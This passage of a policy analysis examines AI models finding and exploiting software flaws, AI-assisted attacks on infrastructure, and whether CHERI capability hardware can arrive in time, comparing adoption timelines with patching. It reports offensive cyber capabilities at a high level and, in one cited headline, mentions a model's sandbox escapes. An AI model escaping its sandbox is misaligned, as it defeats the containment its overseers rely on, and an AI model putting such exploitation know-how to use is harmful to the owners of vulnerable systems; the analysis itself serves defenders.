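In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code on an isolated system and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, ran the program to test for possible flaws and wrote a report showing how to reproduce any it found. Each copy of the model started from a different file, so that hundreds of copies would not all find the same flaw. Another copy then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

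The model found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including thousands that it rated high or critical. Human experts reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating in 89% of them.

Its skill at exploiting flaws improved even more. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. These tests left out Firefox's sandbox, which isolates web pages from the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed further flaws. Even so, Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to look for flaws overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning.

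| Task | Stated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings |
| Search FFmpeg, a widely used video library | About $10,000 for several hundred runs | Several important flaws |
| Exploit a known Linux flaw | Under $1,000, in half a day | Full control of the machine from an ordinary account |
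| Exploit a second known Linux flaw, combined with another | Under $2,000, in less than a day | The same |

If the OpenBSD search produced about 40 findings, they cost at most $500 each on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Carlini and colleagues say that turning a published fix into an exploit used to take a skilled researcher days to weeks. Assuming a researcher costs an employer $200,000 a year, or about $4,000 a week, the saving on one exploit may be only a few thousand dollars. AI changes the supply of this work more than its cost, because few people have the skills, but anyone with access to a model that has them can run hundreds of copies at once.

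Anthropic does not appear to have published what share of the findings were memory-safety bugs. Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues describe are of that kind, but this was partly by choice, because their team had experience with such bugs and testing tools can confirm them with almost no false alarms.

The model also found many logic flaws, such as ways to log in without a password. Automated tools have always been bad at finding these because the program does nothing obviously forbidden. If AI makes logic flaws cheap to find too, memory-safety bugs could become a smaller share of what attackers use, and CHERI would then stop a smaller share of attacks.

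### Results since April

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing the model with defenders, began with about 50 organisations. Anthropic invited about 150 more in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company and its first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. By October, the count of verified flaws from April to July alone had reached at least 129,000, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026). Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had added another 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were high or critical severity.

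Developers have fixed open-source flaws much more slowly than AI has found them. By 22 May, they had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

The security company VulnCheck has followed Anthropic's public record of its open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares two dates:

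| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, including unconfirmed ones | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Recorded as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Duplicates of flaws already known | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |

The record misses some fixes. VulnCheck counted 442 entries credited to Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, but that is still only about 1% of the findings.

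VulnCheck also doubts that the findings are as serious as Anthropic suggests. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to assess the other nine. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*).

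These are fair criticisms of how Anthropic counts and rates flaws, but they don't undermine the main result. When outside security firms and Anthropic checked 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical, 91% were real and 62% deserved the rating. The CVE catalogue gained 93,450 entries between January and early November 2026, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. AI probably accounts for much of that increase, though more organisations now add entries too.

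Independent tests also show rapid progress. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK government's AI Security Institute found the largest improvement in simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI, a research group, compared about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and called Mythos Preview a major advance in developing exploits.

In April, the institute's tests also suggested that Mythos Preview could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. By late May, though, it had become the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, including one on an industrial control system.

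Other companies' models are also useful for attacks. Eftimakis reports in *AI has compressed the attack timeline* that the start-up Buzz combined publicly available models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into an agent that exploited known flaws automatically. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is measurably changing how quickly people discover and exploit flaws, and which types they discover.

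Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, seven months after Mythos Preview, and reported that it was better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### Controllers and programs without source code

Most published results come from open-source software, but makers of controllers, meters and medical devices usually keep their source code secret. A buyer gets only the compiled program, which consists of processor instructions without the names and comments that help people understand source code.

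Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it used to. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs, then search both the reconstructed code and the originals for flaws. It found flaws that could crash servers remotely, flaws that gave control of desktop computers, and flaws in phone firmware that gave full control of the phone.

Phone firmware is the most similar of these to controller software, but there is less evidence on controllers themselves. Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, reports tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers used by water utilities and other industries. Helping a person exploit a device is easier than finding a new flaw in its firmware without help.

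Controllers may be harder for AI to search in one respect, because their firmware needs particular chips and sensors to run. The model can run FFmpeg thousands of times and see whether it crashes, but to test firmware this way, a researcher must imitate the hardware in software or connect a real device. That adds cost, though a second-hand controller is cheap for a government or a criminal group.

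In other respects, controllers are probably easier targets, because many old ones have few layers of defence. The Linux kernel has several, and Mythos Preview failed to exploit it over a network even after several thousand scans.

Embedded devices also contain open-source components that anyone can search for flaws. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found one in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. The wolfSSL developers have fixed it, but each device maker must add the fix to its own firmware, and each owner must then install it.

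### How attackers are using AI

Attackers were getting faster before these models existed. According to Google's Mandiant unit, the average time between a patch and the first attacks fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI can shorten this further because a patch shows which code was wrong. Google has since reported that an AI framework turned patches into exploits with no human involvement (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

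In the second half of 2026, governments began to report AI in real attacks. On 19 August, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and its partners warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers in the US. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) reports that the attackers also used known vulnerabilities. *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks* (Paganini, 2026) says the warning covers every generation of Siemens' S7 range from the S7-200 on. That includes the S7-300, which many plants will use for years.

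AI mainly reduces the time and expertise attackers need. In *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026), a security specialist says that an attacker once had to buy a controller or study its manuals. A language model can now explain much of the equipment and write the first version of a tool.

The attacks on US water utilities in July were also more widespread than first reported. The US cybersecurity agency CISA counted more than 100 targeted systems in at least 12 states, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*. Most were controllers connected directly to a mobile modem. CISA said none of the attacks caused significant disruption. It is unclear how much AI contributed to the attacks.

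By November, several European governments had described attacks in which AI agents did much of the work. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports five confirmed cases in Switzerland. Four attacks succeeded, including two of the three on operators of critical infrastructure, but none caused major disruption. Italy's response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. A week earlier, the European Commission had taken some services offline to contain an AI-assisted attack, according to Arghire's *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (2026).

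Most of these attacks probably did not depend on memory-safety bugs. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre lists exposed passwords, faulty configurations, missing authentication and weak programming interfaces as the ways in. Capability hardware would not stop any of these. Attackers may turn to memory-safety bugs more often if system owners fix the easier weaknesses, and AI has made those bugs cheaper to find.

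Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, partly determine how widely the best attack skills spread. No public measure appears to exist of how many months they trail the leading models on cyber tests. On general tests, they were an estimated four to eight months behind at the end of 2025. If the same gap applied to cyber skills, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to develop equally capable models soon.

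The Swiss agency says the number of attack tools that use AI and are freely available online has nearly doubled since October. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) describes attackers moving towards autonomous attacks.

### A test on capability hardware

A flaw that Mythos Preview found has already provided a small test of CHERI. The flaw, CVE-2026-4747, had been in the FreeBSD operating system for 17 years and let anyone on the internet take full control of a machine running FreeBSD's file-sharing service. After the initial request, the model found the flaw and wrote a working exploit without human help.

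The mistake is the same as in the example of the 20-byte name in a 16-byte buffer. FreeBSD copied up to 400 bytes from an incoming message into a buffer with room for only 96. A compiler setting left this buffer without one of FreeBSD's usual defences against overflows.

CheriBSD, the CHERI version of FreeBSD, contains the same code. A researcher in the University of Cambridge's CHERI group studied the public exploits and wrote a program that carries out the first step of the attack, the overflow. Davis reports in *CHERI memory safety mitigates LLM-discovered vulnerability in FreeBSD* that the processor detected the bounds violation and stopped the write before it corrupted any memory, and the kernel then crashed. An attacker could no longer take over the machine but could still crash it, so Davis lowers the severity from critical to high.

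This was a fair test in one way, because CHERI's designers did not know about the flaw when they built the hardware. It also shows that CHERI can stop an AI-written attack without anyone having found or fixed the bug. But it is a single case, and a simple stack overflow is the kind of bug that CHERI handles best. The protection also depended on the kernel's own code using capabilities, and most of the code in a hybrid kernel does not use them.

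The table compares this flaw with others that Anthropic's models or partners found. VulnCheck has seen attackers exploit only two of the 442 flaws it credits to Anthropic, and those are the last two in the table. The Hacker News describes both. Only the FreeBSD result comes from a test on CHERI.

| Software | What goes wrong | Likely effect of CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD file sharing | A message overflows a buffer on the stack | Prevents takeover, but the machine crashes |
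| FFmpeg | The program writes a few bytes outside its allotted memory | Probably stops the program at the faulty write |
| OpenBSD networking | The kernel writes through an empty pointer and crashes | None, since the machine still crashes |
| wolfSSL | The library accepts a forged certificate | Probably none |
| Ghost, a website publishing system | An attacker can insert database commands | None |
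| Rejetto HTTP File Server | An attacker can forge a login session | None |

Two exploited flaws are too few to estimate what share of such flaws CHERI would stop, but they show that attackers use whatever flaws work, whether or not they involve memory.

AI should make CHERI's checks more valuable relative to some other defences. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that merely make an attack tedious to become much weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. Repeated attempts do not make a bounds check easier to get past.

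In spring 2026, Davis thought it was unclear whether AI was radically changing bug discovery or was one more technique for finding bugs that earlier tools had missed. Automated code analysis and fuzzing, which feeds a program random input until it crashes, had each produced a wave of discoveries too. It would take more time and a larger collection of bugs to tell.

The results since then suggest a real change in how many flaws are found and how much skill it takes to exploit them. Earlier tools could crash a program but seldom wrote a complete attack. It is still unclear whether the pace will last, because a few months of results can't show how many flaws remain.

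### How long will the exposure window last?

Anthropic expects a turbulent transition and then an advantage for defenders. Carlini and colleagues compare AI with fuzzing, which people feared would help attackers. At first it did, but developers now routinely use it to find bugs before attackers do. If developers search their code with AI before releasing it, attackers will have fewer flaws to find.

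This forecast is plausible for a web browser that updates itself every few weeks, but much less so for a controller that left the factory in 2015. Better testing of new code does not change the program already on that controller, and each fix for a newer version shows attackers where to look in the old one. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that published flaws can be more dangerous than unpublished ones. They gave Mythos Preview 100 known Linux flaws. It selected 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them.

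Others expect attackers to keep the advantage. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told Sabin that "adversaries will always have an upper hand because of speed" when defence depends on slow budgets and legislation. Eftimakis, of the CHERI Alliance, argues that AI can now exploit a flaw faster than people can patch it, and that the gap is growing. Both work for organisations that promote alternatives to manual patching.

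Their argument is strongest for devices that rarely get patches. If a plant installs updates once a year, cutting the time attackers need to write an exploit from five days to five hours makes little difference, because either way they will have it before the plant installs the patch. AI affects such a plant more by increasing the number of flaws found and the number of people able to exploit them.

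But an exploitable flaw leads to an attack only if an attacker can reach the device and has a reason to attack it. Very few of the flaws Anthropic has published are known to have been used in real attacks, and the known attacks on infrastructure have mostly caused limited damage. So even if attackers always move faster than defenders, the result need not be constant disasters.

A more hopeful view is that old software contains a limited number of bugs, and AI will eventually find them all. The jump in duplicates in Anthropic's record is some evidence for this, since it means several people are finding the same flaws.

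The overlap between searches can give a rough idea of how many flaws remain. Suppose two teams search a program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program probably contains about 200 flaws that such teams could find. If only five are the same, the estimate rises to about 2,000. Duplicates make up 4.4% of Anthropic's findings, which would suggest that most flaws are still undiscovered, but the true overlap is probably higher because nobody has yet compared most of the findings with other people's.

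Recent results from Firefox, one of the most carefully tested programs in the world, are another reason for doubt. Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in it as an earlier model had found two versions before. Attackers can find more flaws as models improve, and developers keep adding new code.

Even if researchers found every flaw, only owners who install the fixes would benefit. If a controller ships with 30 flaws, and its maker fixes the three that researchers find each year, the latest firmware will have none of the 30 after ten years. But a controller whose owner never updated it will still have all 30, and all of them will be public.

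So the exposure window could close within a few years for software that updates quickly. For a device that never gets patches, none of these forecasts has the window closing before the owner replaces the device or blocks attackers from reaching it.

### Months against decades

The table compares the central estimates for capability hardware with the time an available patch usually takes to reach each kind of device. The patch times are judgements based on who has to install the update.

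| Equipment | Half have capability hardware | Years from now | Usual time for a patch to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home routers | 2036 | 10 | Days if the internet provider manages the router, possibly never if the owner does |
| Phones | 2037 | 11 | Weeks while the maker supports the phone, never afterwards |
| Cloud servers | 2038 | 11.5 | Days to weeks |
| Company and public-sector servers | 2038 | 12 | Weeks to months |
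| Business network equipment | 2038 | 12 | Weeks to months |
| Medical devices | 2043 | 17 | Months |
| Smart meters | 2044 | 17.5 | Weeks to months |
| Industrial controllers | 2044 | 17.5 | A year or more, and often never |
| Cars | 2047 | 21 | Weeks for remote updates, possibly never if the car must visit a dealer |

The wait for half of controllers to have capability hardware is 30 times as long as the seven months between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2. The low estimate for controllers is 2037. By then, attackers will have had Mythos Preview's abilities for about a decade, even if open-weight models trail the leaders by a year instead of four to eight months.

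Devices that get new chips late often get patches late too. Replacing a chip and installing a patch can both require a planned shutdown and, for certified devices, new test evidence. Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, describes the resulting problem for US infrastructure, where AI keeps finding serious flaws while businesses struggle to upgrade ageing systems.

Slow patching matters more as AI finds more flaws, because the average number of known, unpatched flaws on a device equals the number disclosed each year multiplied by the average time, in years, before the owner installs each fix.

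Suppose researchers disclose ten flaws a year in a plant's controller and ten in a server, and a patch for each is available immediately. The plant installs updates once a year, so each controller flaw stays unpatched for six months on average. The server's owner installs each patch after two weeks.

| Flaws disclosed each year | Open on the controller | Open on the server |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
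| 40 | 20 | 1.5 |

If AI quadruples the number of disclosures, the controller would have 20 open flaws on average instead of five, and the server would have about one more than it does now. To bring the controller back to five, the plant would have to install updates every three months, which might mean four planned stops a year instead of one.

Some devices don't fit the pattern. A smart meter may get patches quickly but keep its processor for many years. A home router is usually replaced sooner, but if its owner never updates it, it gets no patches until then.

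## What could protect critical systems sooner?

Disconnecting controllers from the internet takes days or weeks and works on equipment of any age. Patching can work within months if owners install the patches. If owners first fit capability hardware in the gateways where a plant's network meets the outside world, it could protect some critical sites by the early 2030s, about ten years before half of industrial controllers have it. Regulation is doing little to speed up adoption, because none of the main rules in the EU, the US or the UK appears to require memory safety.

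### The most exposed parts first

A plant may have hundreds of computers, but outsiders can usually reach only a few of them directly. The first capability chips would do the most good in these parts:

- **Gateways and firewalls** pass traffic between the plant's network and other networks.
- **Remote-access devices** let staff and suppliers log in from elsewhere.
- **Communication modules** connect a single machine to a network.
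- **Security controllers** are small chips that hold a device's keys and check its software before it starts.

Attackers already exploit memory-safety bugs in products that companies use at the edge of their networks. In *CHERI: quantifying the value of a strategic imperative* (2026), Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, points to recent flaws in products from Citrix, Ivanti and WatchGuard.

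In September 2025, CISA ordered federal agencies to deal immediately with two flaws in Cisco firewalls. CHERI could have stopped attackers from using the first, a buffer overflow, to run their own code. It would not have prevented the second, which let them reach functions that should have required a login.

The UK's deployment programme has chosen several products of this type. According to Ravishankar, the programme identified 25 high-risk subsystems, shortlisted six uses and planned four projects. One project is a device that isolates the displays of high-security workstations, and another is a module that protects positioning and timing equipment. The gateway that UKRI is funding is also of this type.

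A gateway with a small capability processor might have the same lead time as an industrial controller, which would put the first ones on sale between the end of 2029 and the end of 2031. Owners who took 18 months to replace their gateways would finish between mid-2031 and mid-2033. A powerful firewall needs a larger processor, so the same owners might not have one until mid-2034.

### A substation with one gateway and 40 controllers

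Suppose an electricity substation has 40 controllers, and its only official connection to the outside runs through one gateway. Replacing all the controllers could take ten years at four a year, but engineers can replace the gateway in one visit.

The table shows what this might achieve against 100 intrusions that would have succeeded against the old gateway. The split among the three routes is invented. The results are based on the assumptions that CHERI stops two-thirds of the attacks on memory-safety bugs, in line with Microsoft's review, and that stronger login checks stop half of the attacks in the second row.

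| Route into the substation | Old gateway | Capability gateway | Capability gateway and stronger logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory-safety bug in the gateway | 40 | 13 | 13 |
| Stolen password or faulty settings | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| An engineer's laptop, a supplier's modem or another way around the gateway | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 53 |

Attackers would probably also move to the routes that remained open, so the real improvement could be smaller.

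An intruder who gets past the gateway reaches 40 controllers that still have all their old flaws. An intruder with a valid password may not need to exploit a flaw, because many industrial protocols let anyone on the network send commands. If the control room is allowed to open a circuit breaker remotely, the gateway will also pass on that command from an attacker using an operator's account.

The gateway could also pass on an attack without being harmed itself. For example, a 20-byte name may fit in the gateway's buffer but overflow a 16-byte buffer in the controller. To prevent this, the gateway has to unpack each message, check it against the protocol's rules and build a clean copy. That takes more design work than recompiling an existing gateway.

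Engineers can limit the damage further by dividing the controllers into five groups of eight, with a firewall around each group. An attacker who takes over one controller can then reach only seven others directly, instead of 39. Engineers also need a plan for a gateway that crashes when CHERI stops an overflow. While it is down, the substation's relays can keep protecting the lines on their own, but the control room may be unable to monitor the site.

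### What the EU law requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers most network-connected products sold in the EU. Its first major duties took effect on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send a warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available.

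The main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws and fix new flaws without delay during a support period. That period must last at least five years, unless the product has a shorter expected life, and should be longer for products that people use for longer, such as industrial control systems.

The Act's security requirements do not mention memory safety. The closest one calls for "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques", and a manufacturer could probably argue that older defences such as non-executable memory are enough. SCI Semiconductor's 2025 guide to the Act presents the ICENI chip as a way to comply and suggests that security patches may no longer be necessary. This is overstated, because the Act still requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities, and a bug that crashes a capability device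 can be a vulnerability.

The Act's main requirements also don't apply to products sold before the December 2027 deadline unless someone substantially modifies them, although the reporting duties already apply to these products. Identical spare parts are exempt, so a plant can keep repairing its Siemens S7-300 controllers for as long as it can find parts. Cars and medical devices fall under separate laws.

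The deadline applies to each new unit sold, even if the design is old, so some manufacturers will have to update or withdraw old models. Siemens will stop selling its first-generation S7-1200 in October 2027, two months before the deadline, though it may have other reasons.

Although the Act could improve the security of new equipment this decade, its timing could slow the arrival of capability chips in the next. Manufacturers preparing products for 2027 have to choose ordinary processors, because no capability chip appears to be in volume production. If they sell those designs for ten years, customers will still be buying products with ordinary processors in 2037.

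The Act requires stricter checks for products it lists as important than for ordinary ones. The list, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The CRA; Annexes I–VIII*, includes exposed devices such as routers, VPN products and firewalls, as well as microcontrollers with security functions. The EU could speed up the adoption of capability hardware by making strong memory safety part of the standards for those checks, at least once suitable chips are on sale.

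### US orders and UK purchasing

The United States has gone further with old equipment, but only inside the federal government. In February 2026, CISA ordered civilian agencies to remove edge devices that their makers no longer support. Edge devices include routers, firewalls and VPN gateways. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* gives the timetable:

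| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| May 2026 | List the devices on their networks that are on CISA's end-of-support list |
| February 2027 | Replace devices that had already passed the end of support |
| August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| February 2028 | Have a continuous process for finding devices that are nearing the end of support |

This order shortens the service lives of devices that some agencies would otherwise have kept for years. It does not require the replacements to be memory-safe, so an agency can replace an old firewall with a new one that has an ordinary processor. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) urges other organisations to follow the order, but they don't have to.

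A second order followed in June. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies must now set their patching deadlines by the risk of each flaw. This should get the most dangerous flaws fixed sooner, but it doesn't replace any hardware.

Industrial equipment has no comparable order. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) describes a proposal for such an order by a coalition of security firms and infrastructure operators. The coalition says CISA does not fully know what industrial equipment agencies own. Federal auditors found in September 2026 that most civilian agencies had not met 2023 requirements for connected devices and operational technology (OT). Agencies would find an order hard to carry out if they don't know what equipment they have.

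The proposed order would cover only federal agencies, so it would not bind the water utilities that attackers targeted in July. Ampyx Cyber's *Would a CISA OT Directive Regulate Utilities?* makes this point and cites an audit that found CISA unable to enforce its directives. The coalition hopes that private operators would copy the requirements anyway. That could take years, and small utilities with little money would probably be last.

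Britain funds and promotes CHERI but does not require it. In March 2026, PA Consulting and DSIT launched the CHERI Adoption Collective, which includes BT, National Grid, the energy company SSE, and the chip suppliers Codasip, EnSilica and SCI (PA Consulting, 2026). The Collective wants to shape purchasing specifications, but its members have not publicly committed to buying a set number of chips. Ravishankar says suppliers invest more readily when several buyers show interest together, so a joint order would be more useful than another pilot.

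DSIT's 2024 study said government departments should recommend or require memory safety when they buy equipment, with guidance on which approaches qualify. There is no public sign of a general requirement so far. One difficulty is that buyers have no agreed standard to cite. The CHERI Alliance's *Building a Safer Digital Future* argues that such a standard would let buyers, regulators and insurers demand memory safety. Memory-safe languages could also meet the standard, so it would not guarantee a market for CHERI.

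A strict purchasing rule would help with industrial controllers, but only by about two and a half years. In the central estimate, half of them have capability hardware by mid-2044. A rule that cut the ramp from ten years to five would move that date to the end of 2041. Adding a rule that made owners replace controllers after ten years instead of 15 would move it to mid-2039, but owners would then have to buy 50% more controllers each year.

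### Defences that work on existing equipment

Several other defences need no capability chips. The times below are judgements about how soon each could protect a typical system if work starts now.

| Defence | Time to effect | Where it can work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Days to months | Nearly all equipment | Intruders who get inside or have valid passwords |
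| AI-assisted patching | Days for cloud servers, a year or more for many controllers | Software with active support, if owners install updates | Undiscovered flaws and abandoned products |
| Memory tagging | Weeks if the chip supports it | Recent phones and some servers | Some memory-safety bugs, and all logic flaws |
| Memory-safe languages | Months for a small component, many years for a large system | Old and new chips, if the maker supplies an update | Logic flaws and the remaining C and C++ code |
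| Formal verification | One to three years | Small critical components | Errors in the specification and in unverified code |

**Network isolation** is the best first step for old controllers. Removing or properly protecting mobile modems would have blocked the usual way into the US water utilities that attackers targeted in July. This year's drop in exposed Rockwell controllers suggests that owners can act quickly. If a site only needs to send readings out, it can use a one-way device that physically cannot carry commands in.

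Isolation is harder to maintain than to set up. A supplier may install a new modem for maintenance, or an engineer may open a firewall port for a test and forget to close it. The coalition also warns that AI helps intruders move quickly through networks with poor internal barriers. A site therefore needs regular checks for new connections and some isolation inside the plant as well as around it.

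**AI-assisted patching** has made it much cheaper to find and fix flaws. In the August 2025 final of a DARPA competition, automated systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Two months later, Google reported that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. CodeMender can also add bounds checks to existing C code, which provides some of CHERI's protection on ordinary chips.

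Models have improved greatly since then, but the number of flaws to fix has also grown. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) reports that a system using Anthropic's Mythos confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project in six hours. Most of them let an attacker run code without logging in. Writing patches faster also does little for a plant that installs updates only once a year.

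**Memory tagging** can protect some devices after only a settings change or an update. Owners of recent Pixel phones can turn it on, and some Arm server processors support it. But Arm's microcontroller designs don't have it, so it can't protect most small controllers.

Tagging is also weaker if an attacker can keep trying. If a program restarts with new random tags after every failure, an attacker with a one-in-16 chance on each attempt has a 48% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Good monitoring would detect the repeated crashes, but many industrial sites have little monitoring.

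**Memory-safe languages** have the strongest record in a large product. Google reported in November 2025 that memory-safety bugs had fallen below 20% of Android's vulnerabilities. It achieved this mostly by writing new code in Rust, a memory-safe language, rather than rewriting old code. Android then contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, which it fixed before release.

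AI could also make full translation realistic. In December 2025, the Microsoft engineer Galen Hunt described a research goal of one engineer translating a million lines of code in a month. At that rate, the world's roughly 13 billion lines of open-source C and C++ would take about 1,080 engineer-years. That is only twice the rough estimate for porting the same code to CHERI, although it is based on a goal, not a measured result. Watson and colleagues judged in 2024 that a complete rewrite would take at least 30 years, which may already be too pessimistic.

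**Formal verification** means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. It used to be too slow for most software. The proof of seL4, a small operating system kernel of about 9,000 lines, took around 20 person-years. AI is also making verification faster. Bursuc and colleagues reported in September 2025 that language models produced verified programs for 82% of test tasks in one verification language and 27% in another. Those tasks were small, but current models should do better.

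Verification would suit the part of a gateway that unpacks and checks messages, because that part is small, handles data from untrusted senders, and follows rules that are mostly written down already. A verified version on an ordinary chip could be ready before the first capability gateway. It would not protect the rest of the gateway's software, so verification could later be combined with capability hardware.

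### Is capability hardware too late?

One argument against spending more on capability hardware is that it would arrive too late. Attackers already have powerful AI tools, and the halfway date for controllers is 2037 even on the low estimate. On this view, governments should spend the money on isolation, patching and safer software instead.

This argument is correct about what will work for at least the next five years. UKRI announced £21 million of support for CHERI technology. Assuming it costs £5,000 to isolate a small industrial site properly, the same money would protect 4,200 sites. By comparison, the July attacks on water utilities targeted more than 100 systems. A government that cannot afford both CHERI and isolation should pay for isolation first.

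But governments can afford both. PA Consulting puts the UK's cyber resilience problem at £27 billion, more than 1,000 times the CHERI funding. Ending that funding would save little, and most chip designers would not work on water company firewalls instead. A pause could also cost more than it saved, because small companies such as SCI might not survive it.

Supporters answer that a delay now has effects for decades. A controller that a plant buys in 2030 may run until 2050. If it has an ordinary chip, the plant may depend on patches and isolation for those 20 years. Whitehouse told a CHERI conference in March that "we have time, but not limitless".

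The argument is right about a single controller but can exaggerate the effect on the whole fleet. Suppose a company has 1,500 controllers, keeps each for 15 years and buys 100 a year. If capability controllers arrive a year late, the company buys 100 more ordinary ones and keeps them for 15 years. This adds 1,500 controller-years of exposure, the same as leaving the whole fleet unprotected for one more year, but the exposure is concentrated at a few sites and lasts 15 years there.

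By the central estimate, the first capability controllers won't go on sale until the end of 2031, so most plants buying in 2030 will have to buy controllers with ordinary chips. They could still avoid keeping those chips until 2050 by choosing controllers with replaceable processor modules and asking the maker to commit to a capability version of the module. Replacing the module would cost much less than replacing the whole controller early.

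The other reply is that patching never ends. PA Consulting and Ravishankar both say that patching and rewriting can't keep up with the amount of old code, but neither gives figures. The earlier example of a controller updated once a year, with 20 open flaws on average, allows a rough test. CHERI would prevent attackers from taking control through roughly half of those flaws, leaving about ten. The plant could get the same result on ordinary hardware by installing updates every six months.

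A second planned stop each year is the quicker solution for a plant that can manage one. Capability hardware has a clear advantage for a plant that can't, or whose supplier has stopped writing patches. It also works against unreported flaws, which the calculation leaves out. But it doesn't remove the need for patches, because the other half of the flaws remain, and some that CHERI blocks can still crash the controller.

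Whitehouse says CHERI's supporters need to quantify the returns, keep reducing the cost of adoption and show that no better strategy for memory safety exists at the same scale. AI repair makes that last point harder to show. In 2024, recompiling old code for CHERI was far easier than rewriting it in Rust. If AI can translate and test the code cheaply, CHERI loses much of that advantage, and the translated program can run on an ordinary chip.

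AI repair is most likely to reduce the need for capability hardware in phones and cloud servers, where the owners of the software can update it quickly. Some need would remain because nobody can be sure that AI has found every bug, large systems will contain some C code for a long time, and suppliers may not let anyone translate their closed libraries. Hardware checks would still catch mistakes in that code.

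Neither approach protects an old controller until someone installs the new chip or the translated code. The two approaches compete mainly in new products. A manufacturer choosing a processor in 2032 may be able to pick between a capability chip running recompiled C and an ordinary chip running code that AI has translated into Rust. If both pass the same tests, the manufacturer will probably choose the one that is cheaper to certify, but there is no public evidence yet on which that will be.
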